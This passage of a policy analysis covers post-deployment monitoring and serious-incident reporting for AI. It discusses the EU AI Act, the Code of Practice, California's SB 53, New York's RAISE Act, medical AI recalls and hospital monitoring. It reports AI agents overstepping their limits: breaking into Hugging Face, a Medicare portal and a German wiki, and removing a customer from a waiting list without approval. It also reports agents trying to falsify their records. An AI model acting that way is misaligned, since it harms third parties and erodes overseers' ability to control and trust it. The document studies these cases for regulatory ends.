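The Code also gives outside evaluators a part in monitoring. Signatories should give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can't sue or block evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. It also can't train its models on their tests without permission. These terms are better for evaluators than those OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation, but a signatory can withhold access if it considers the model at least as safe as one it has already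 assessed. It also sets the criteria for selecting evaluators, though it has to publish them.

The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* supports keeping records continuously because, by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may already be scattered or overwritten. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodically assessing things that change slowly, such as safety culture, reviewing major releases and incidents as they happen, and using automated checks for settings that can change overnight.

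### Studying use without reading everyone's conversations

A chatbot's logs are the best evidence of how people use it, but they may also contain details of users' illnesses, debts and quarrels. The Code mentions privacy-preserving logging as one possible method but doesn't prescribe a technique.

Anthropic described one approach, called Clio, in 2024. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions only of groups large enough not to expose an individual. Analysts can learn, for example, that many people use a chatbot for medical advice, without an employee reading anyone's questions.

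A company can also add random noise to its counts. If the noise typically changes a count by about ten, a total of 10,000 remains useful, but the company learns almost nothing from a total of five. This protects the privacy of those five people, but it also hides them if they are planning a chemical attack. Methods that reveal common uses are therefore poor at finding rare and dangerous ones. To find those, companies need filters that examine individual conversations, with strict limits on who may read the flagged ones.

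Summaries can also be wrong. If the model that writes them misses a subtle kind of manipulation, the totals will omit it no matter how many conversations the company includes. An outside auditor could test this by adding artificial conversations with known contents and checking whether they turn up in the right groups.

Hospitals can protect privacy by keeping records on site. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a system that processes X-rays inside each hospital and shares only totals. The system deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days. At one of the two sites, the researchers extracted the data too late and lost two of their three sets of results. Deleting data quickly reduces the damage from a leak, but it can also destroy evidence of a fault that takes months to notice. Keeping the weekly totals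 for longer would have avoided much of this loss with little added risk to privacy.

### Adverse-event reports on medical AI

Medicine has the longest record of monitoring AI after sale. Under American rules from 1995, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. The FDA collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

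Among 823 AI devices, Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. (They also attribute over 98% to fewer than five devices, but their own breakdown doesn't support this, because the four most-reported product types add up to 82%.) Most of the 823 devices therefore had few reports or none, which could mean that they are safe, that hardly anyone uses them, or that nobody recognised their errors.

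The reports often contained too little information to investigate. None included the location of the event, which matters especially for AI because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another. The date was missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%.

The categories were unreliable too. Two reports recorded deaths, but the text of both indicated that the device was not to blame. Another recorded an injury after a heart analysis wrongly came back negative, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. A patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, so a ranking by number of reports would have put it near the bottom. Both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people, a failure that could kill someone, although nobody was seriously harmed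 in these cases.

Even with more complete forms, individual reports would miss some faults. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. The device badly overestimates the risk, but no single result proves this, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. A doctor who sees one of the 70 healthy patients therefore has nothing to report. The fault appears only when someone looks at the cases together, which a system of individual reports doesn't do.

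Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also tell the FDA, perhaps every three months, when they significantly update the training data or when the conditions of use change substantially. This would help regulators decide where to look, but they would still need data on outcomes to learn whether a change had done harm.

### What recalls add

Recalls show which problems became serious enough for a manufacturer to act. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these recalls.

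Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the proportion for all devices cleared by the same route. Known faults are not always fixed quickly. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, which suggests that monitoring caught some faults that better testing could have found before sale. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pressed these companies to launch too early. These companies may also sell more devices or have better systems for noticing faults, and the data can't separate these explanations.

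In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices up to August 2024 and counted 43 that manufacturers had recalled, after a median of 458 days. They also searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 devices. They may have missed some records because names differed, but the result suggests that these public records would not have shown outsiders the problems behind about half of the recalls.

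Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a recorded problem in how people used them (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). The numbers are small, and the analysis records only whether a problem appeared, not when, so some reports may have come after the recall. Still, the pattern supports monitoring how nurses and doctors use the devices as well as the software itself.

### Monitoring inside hospitals

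Many hospital AI tools get little monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58% of American hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those had no continuous check for drift. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that, under the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, manufacturers should have a plan to monitor performance.

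In *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, gives one of the most detailed published accounts of monitoring in practice. Its staff watch 17 radiology algorithms that the clinic developed itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Automatic alerts report technical failures every day, staff look at trends every week, and each algorithm gets a full review every year.

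Weekly counts were the simplest indicator and one of the most useful. They showed that two algorithms had stopped running, which an audit of either model's accuracy would have missed. In one case, someone had changed the label on a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the clinic's computer systems had disconnected the algorithm, and staff retired it because a replacement already existed.

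A third algorithm outlines blood vessels in the head and neck. When it worked, specialists finished a case in a median of 19 minutes, compared with 44 minutes without it, but it failed increasingly often during 2024. Specialists reported the failures one at a time, and each looked different. Only the annual review showed that most came from new scanners, and that the underlying cause was very large images and very thin slices. Staff then began work on a new model and stopped sending such scans to the existing one. This stop prevented long delays, but specialists still had to outline those cases by hand.

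The Mayo Clinic both made and used these algorithms, so the code, the logs and the doctors were all in the same organization. A company that sells a triage tool to 50 hospitals would find the same investigation much harder.

Luis and colleagues tried monitoring AI products without knowing the true outcomes. They ran two commercial products on 898 past chest X-rays from one group of British hospitals and 564 from another. Their system flagged 78 of the first group's images as unusual, mostly because of real problems such as badly positioned patients. Cumulative sum charts also gave four signals that a product had begun to report a finding more or less often. Some or all of these may have been false alarms, because each chart had about a 5% chance of one and the researchers ran separate charts for increases and decreases in every finding.

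They also asked four readers at each site to accept or reject the AI's results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at the first site. At the second, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to their statistical model. The readers may have become too trusting or correctly learned that the product was reliable, but nobody can tell which without the true diagnoses. A provider that treated rising agreement as proof of success could therefore mistake excessive trust, which lets errors through, for good performance.

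In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) followed a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the medical notes. Canvas Medical makes the tool and employs several of the researchers. In one early error, the tool recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. The team traced this to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote them and changed the speech recognition software. Complaints about such errors then fell sharply.

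Over three months, the share of doctors' comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%. There were only 107 comments, and the percentages don't measure how many notes contained errors. Doctors may have stopped reporting faults they had got used to, and there was no comparison group.

The company's own tests suggest that some of the progress came from better language models built by other companies. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, and the team used them to compare seven versions of the tool. The first four versions, including three with changes to its instructions and structure, had median scores between 83% and 84%. The score rose to about 95% when the team switched to newer language models. Monitoring may have found the right faults to fix, but most of the measured gain came from this switch. The tests also let the team check each change before release, at a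 cost of about $3,600 per version after the clinicians had spent 919 hours on the project.

### Whether monitoring reduces harm

Monitoring can reduce harm only if every step works. The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the last one.

| Step | Evidence | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a change | Weekly counts at the Mayo Clinic exposed two algorithms that had stopped | That hospitals also notice slow losses of accuracy |
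| Tell faults from chance | Most images that Luis and colleagues examined after an alert had a real quality problem | That alerts about outputs or staff behaviour are as reliable |
| Find the cause | Mayo staff traced failures to image size and slice thickness | That providers without such close access could do it too |
| Correct the fault | Complaints about one note-writing tool fell after repairs | That the repairs caused most of the improvement |
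| Reduce harm to patients | None of these studies measured it | That fewer faults mean fewer injuries |

Monitoring probably brings some benefit, since a tool that fails unnoticed can delay a diagnosis and early detection can limit the delay. But the size of the benefit depends heavily on what the provider does after detecting a fault. Suppose a faulty update makes a triage tool rank ten patients too low each week, and the provider takes two weeks to notice, three to find the cause and seven to release a repair. The fault then affects 120 patients. Noticing a week earlier would spare ten of them, whereas restoring the old version as soon as the provider noticed the fault, after two weeks, would spare 100.

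Responding quickly to an alarm also carries risks, because the alarm may be false and the old version may have worse faults. A hospital that switches the tool off goes back to relying on unaided nurses, who also make mistakes. Whether this protects patients depends on how much the tool was helping them, which nobody has measured for most devices. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the American figures.

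A fairer test would introduce the same monitoring at hospitals in random order and compare delayed treatment and deaths before and after each hospital started. All the hospitals would need to record outcomes in the same way from the beginning, even before their monitoring starts. Serious harm from one tool is rare, so the trial would probably need dozens of hospitals and several tools to detect a difference.

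## Serious incidents: reporting, correction and recall

If a provider's monitoring shows that its system has seriously harmed someone, the AI Act requires the provider to tell a regulator and correct the fault, and the regulator can order it to take the system off the market. These duties, including the reporting duty in Article 73, cover high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have their own reporting duty, which the Commission can enforce.

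### What counts as a serious incident

The definition, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

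Providers may have to report almost any kind of fault, but only if its result is serious enough. According to the law firm Hunton, the Commission's draft guidance mentions misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. If software that ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service stops working for an hour, the provider has to report it only if this has a serious result, such as a patient being seriously harmed because the ambulance was late.

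A near miss therefore doesn't count. Suppose the software puts a caller who is having a stroke at the bottom of the queue, and an alert dispatcher sends an ambulance anyway. The next dispatcher may not notice the mistake, but nothing on the list has happened yet. EU medical device law is stricter, because it also covers events that might have led to death or serious harm. The provider of the hospital triage tool, which is a medical device, would have to report much the same mistake. The best argument for the AI Act's narrower rule is that authorities with few technical staff could otherwise get more reports of errors that someone caught than they can handle.

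Discrimination can be a serious incident even if nobody is injured, but it may not happen on a particular date. A hiring tool might rank women returning from parental leave slightly lower after each retraining. The reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that compares groups once a year may report much later than one that does so every month. The duty to monitor limits this advantage, because a provider that avoids looking breaches that duty. Once the provider is aware, the Act allows only two days to report a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach that harms people in several EU countries, even if the pattern took a year to emerge.

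People sometimes harm themselves after talking to a chatbot. The words "directly or indirectly" seem to cover harm that results from a user's own decision, so the provider can't rely on that decision alone. Causation is harder to establish. At the EU's general suicide rate of roughly 10 per 100,000 a year, a chatbot with 10 million EU users would have about 1,000 users die by suicide each year even if it had no influence on them. A user's death is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the provider has to examine the conversations. A link is reasonably likely if the chatbot encouraged the suicide, but not if the user only discussed homework with it months earlier. Most chatbots aren't high-risk systems, so any duty to report would usually come from the rules for models.

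The definition of a serious incident fits worst when an agent breaks into another organisation's computers during a test. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems on the EU market, and an agent in a laboratory is usually neither high-risk nor on the market. Even a break-in by a released product might not qualify if the agent only read a few internal files.

Small harms to strangers fall outside the definition too. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, ASD (2026), discussed an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and couldn't undo the removal. Regulators don't need reports about gym classes, but an agent could remove someone from a hospital's waiting list in the same way.

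### The deadlines in Article 73

The provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. It must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. The limit is two days for widespread infringements and for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a water company's pumps fail, it may not know within two days whether the disruption is irreversible, so its software supplier would be wise to report anyway.

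A provider might try to use the causal-link condition to delay reporting, by investigating slowly and saying that it hasn't found a link yet. This would be risky because the outer time limits run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and Article 73(5) lets it send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

The time limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, but it is less clear whose awareness counts if the deployer learns of the incident first. Suppose a caller dies on 3 March 2028 after the ranking software misjudged the call, and the ambulance service knows that day but tells the provider only on 11 March. If the ambulance service's knowledge counts, the provider has until 13 March to report. Otherwise it has until 21 March. The later date seems more likely, because the reference to deployers makes sense for cases in which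 a deployer can't reach the provider and has to report the incident itself. A contract that requires the ambulance service to tell the provider of any death within a day would make the question much less important.

The provider must tell the authorities before starting an investigation that could disturb the evidence, but it doesn't need their permission. This rule covers investigations, not repairs, so on a literal reading a provider can restore the previous version at once to protect callers. It should keep an exact copy of the faulty version first, because the repair could otherwise destroy the evidence.

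The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must immediately inform the Commission of the incident, whether or not it has taken any measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the bodies that protect them. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision report to the AI Office instead.

Providers of medical devices report injuries and deaths under device law, and only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. If the triage tool's March update harmed older patients and also amounted to unlawful age discrimination, the provider would have to file a report under each law.

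In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form for high-risk systems. The notice announcing them, *AI Act* (2025), lists the aims as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. The Commission also wanted the EU's approach to match international work, including the OECD's common reporting framework. Common forms would help authorities recognise the same fault in different countries.

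### Reporting on general-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a separate form for these reports. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, the Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

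The Act sets no reporting deadline in days for models, but the voluntary Code of Practice does. The Code also adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which suits AI agents better than the Act's definition. It includes cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights, and a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. After its first report, a company that has signed the Code must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

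California and New York have passed their own laws for developers of frontier models, meaning the models that take the most computing power to train.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
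| What they report | Serious incidents | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | "Critical safety incidents" | Much the same as in California, after amendments in 2026 |
| To whom | The national authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
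| How fast | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions and widespread infringements | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| In force | December 2027 at the earliest | Now | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

New York's usual deadline is the shortest, but it is of little use for incidents the law doesn't cover. An authority would probably learn more from the Code's broader list of incidents, even if it had to wait five days for a report.

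### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's law

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, and the second is loss of control over a model with the same result. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

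OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Goyal and colleagues cite the break-in as a serious incident that triggered no mandatory report, because nobody was hurt and no reported loss came near $1 billion. The Decoder reports that the agents also compromised login details on four other platforms, but this makes no difference under a law that bases mandatory reporting on injuries and very large losses.

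The rule on deception comes closest to applying. OpenAI's exercises measured hacking, so the company might not have been able to argue that it had designed them to elicit deception of its own staff. The outside investigators found agents that had tried out ways to falsify their records, but these trials were small and obvious. California would also have had to show that the trials revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

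OpenAI has signed the EU's Code, under which it would have had five days to report the attack after learning that its model was involved. It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so the report would have been due by 25 July, unless the company successfully argued that the AI Act doesn't apply to tests before release.

California's legislators chose a narrow definition of an incident because developers run huge numbers of tests in which they try to make models misbehave, and a duty to report every instance would discourage testing. But the law could have excluded behaviour that stays inside the test and still covered an agent that gets into a third party's computers.

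### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to study medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts released in parliament, reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent obtained public and non-public files, but that investigators had found no evidence of access to personal information.

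Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) puts OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach at nearly three months. That period includes the time before OpenAI knew. Separating detection, disclosure and public notice shows where the time went:

| Stage | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by OpenAI | 19 June | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| Disclosure to the agency that runs the website | 12 August | 10 September | 29 |
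| Public notice by the prime minister | 10 September | 24 September | 14 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a breach could not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found this one. To find it sooner, the company would have needed to monitor its agents' activity on outside websites in real time. The government's own systems didn't flag the breach either.

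A reporting deadline could have shortened the next stage. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, the Code's five days on 17 August and Article 73's 15 days on 27 August. OpenAI's email arrived two weeks after the last of these deadlines. But the breach probably wouldn't have counted as a serious incident under Article 73 or a critical safety incident in New York, because it caused none of the listed harms. These rules also don't require a developer to tell the victim, so a prompt report to the AI Office in Brussels might not have reached Canberra any sooner.

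OpenAI eventually wrote to an address where the public can report security flaws. Its email described a vulnerability, said that a model had used it to read internal files, and offered a briefing. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

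The agency had good reason to fix the flaw before telling the public, since an early announcement could have invited other attackers. But part of the delay came from confusion about the kind of event it was dealing with. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, so officials were slow to consider the wider consequences of an agent that had exceeded its task. The review also judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), saying that it should have responded better.

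The review recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting with fixed deadlines, including for misaligned behaviour and break-ins by agents. This would cover more than SB 53 because reporting wouldn't depend on an injury. On 10 November the government announced that it would make reporting of AI security breaches mandatory and set up an AI safety regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. To prevent a repeat, the law would need to name a recipient who reads reports at weekends, and require developers to tell the organisation whose systems their agent entered.

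### Correction, withdrawal and recall

A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must correct it immediately, without waiting for an order. If correction isn't enough, the provider may have to withdraw or recall the system. Withdrawal stops a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching new customers. Recall means getting the system back from existing customers, taking it out of service or disabling it.

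If a national authority finds that a hiring tool, for example, breaks the high-risk requirements, Article 79 requires the authority to order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within at most 15 working days, or sooner if product law sets a shorter limit. The provider must take corrective action for every affected copy in the EU, even though the order comes from one country.

If the provider doesn't act adequately, the authority restricts the tool in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other countries. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must restrict the tool too. If someone objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide. A hiring tool could therefore stay on sale in most of the EU until early 2029 if its provider refused to cooperate. For banned uses of AI, the deadline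 for objections is 30 days and the Commission has 60 days to decide.

Authorities can already use Article 79 to enforce the rules that are in force, such as the bans. For medical devices and some other products, the procedures in product law apply instead, if those procedures protect people equally well.

Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The ambulance software might meet every standard and reach the accuracy stated in its instructions, yet regularly underrate strokes in callers who speak the local language poorly. The standards may not have included a test for this. The authority must consult the body that protects fundamental rights, and can then require the provider to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk, without having to prove that the provider broke any rule.

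Providers can't know in advance what an order under Article 82 will require, but the Commission reviews each national measure and decides whether it is justified, which offers some protection. Without the article, an authority that found a dangerous gap in the standards would have to wait for someone to rewrite them. Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, so authorities can't use it against an ordinary chatbot, and it has no practical effect before December 2027.

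### What a recall can achieve

A provider can quickly recall a model hosted on its own servers by disabling it or sending every request to an older version, but some customers won't be ready. If a provider switches off a triage tool on a Saturday night, 40 emergency departments may have to rank patients by hand with weekend staff. Hospitals should practise working without the tool in advance. An older version is a safe replacement only if somebody has checked that it still works with the hospital's current software.

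AI built into a physical product takes longer to recall. Some devices install updates over the internet, but others need a visit from a technician. Ten technicians who can each update eight bedside monitors a day would need 25 working days to update 2,000 of them. It may be safer to disable only the AI in the meantime, because a monitor can still show the patient's heart rate when it no longer predicts emergencies.

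A provider can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded and may have modified and renamed. The Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return or disablement, so a provider could meet this definition while thousands of copies kept running. It could reduce the harm by publishing the files' hashes with a description of the fault, which would help companies find unmodified copies in their own products. Authorities can then act against anyone who sells a high-risk system built on the model, but they have much less power over a person who runs it at home.

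### Whether reporting reduces harm

No study appears to have measured whether mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents prevents later harm. The laws are too new, so the most useful evidence comes from aviation and medicine.

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for American aviation. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

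The crash is strong evidence that a near miss can contain the information needed to prevent deaths, which counts against the AI Act's exclusion of near misses. It doesn't show how many lives the reporting system has saved, because aircraft, training and warning instruments also improved over the following decades, as flying became much safer. Unlike AI engineers, pilots are on board when something goes wrong, which gives them an added reason to report problems. A warning about one version of a model may also be out of date within weeks, while a warning about a mountain stays true for years.

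In July 1999, American officials recommended suspending a new rotavirus vaccine after receiving 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October, and later studies confirmed the link. Fifteen reports were enough because the condition was rare and usually appeared soon after a dose. The same number of reports about a hiring tool's unfair rejections would prove very little, because those rejections look like ordinary ones.

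Most harm in medicine also goes unreported. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94% never reached a reporting system. In 2012, an inspector at the US health department estimated that hospitals' systems had recorded only 14% of the events that harmed older patients. The hospitals seldom changed their practices in response to the events they did record.

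Suppose a fault in the triage tool harms one patient in 20,000. A hospital with 40,000 visits a year would average two cases, which staff could easily put down to bad luck. Fifty such hospitals would average 100, enough to reveal a pattern if they pooled their reports. If staff reported only 6% of cases, the regulator would receive six reports. They could still be useful if they all described the same kind of patient, but they couldn't show how often the fault occurred. A rise to 12 the next year might mean twice as much harm or just more willingness to report.

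Public databases depend even more on what people happen to notice. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, has collected more than 1,000 cases, mostly from news stories, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also searches the news. Both are useful to auditors looking for failures worth testing, but they are poor measures of how common a failure is, because a chatbot that insults a celebrity gets more press coverage than a credit model that slowly becomes less fair. The Medicare breach couldn't have appeared in either database until the prime minister announced it.

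Companies may also keep quiet about incidents they know of. Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, writes that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. One case doesn't show how often companies stay silent.

An authority could estimate the share of serious incidents that providers of high-risk systems report by checking a random sample of the providers' complaints and logs. If it found 20 serious incidents in the sample and the providers had reported five of them, the estimated reporting rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 11% to 47%. Even this rough estimate would help the authority judge whether a fall in reports meant less harm or less reporting.
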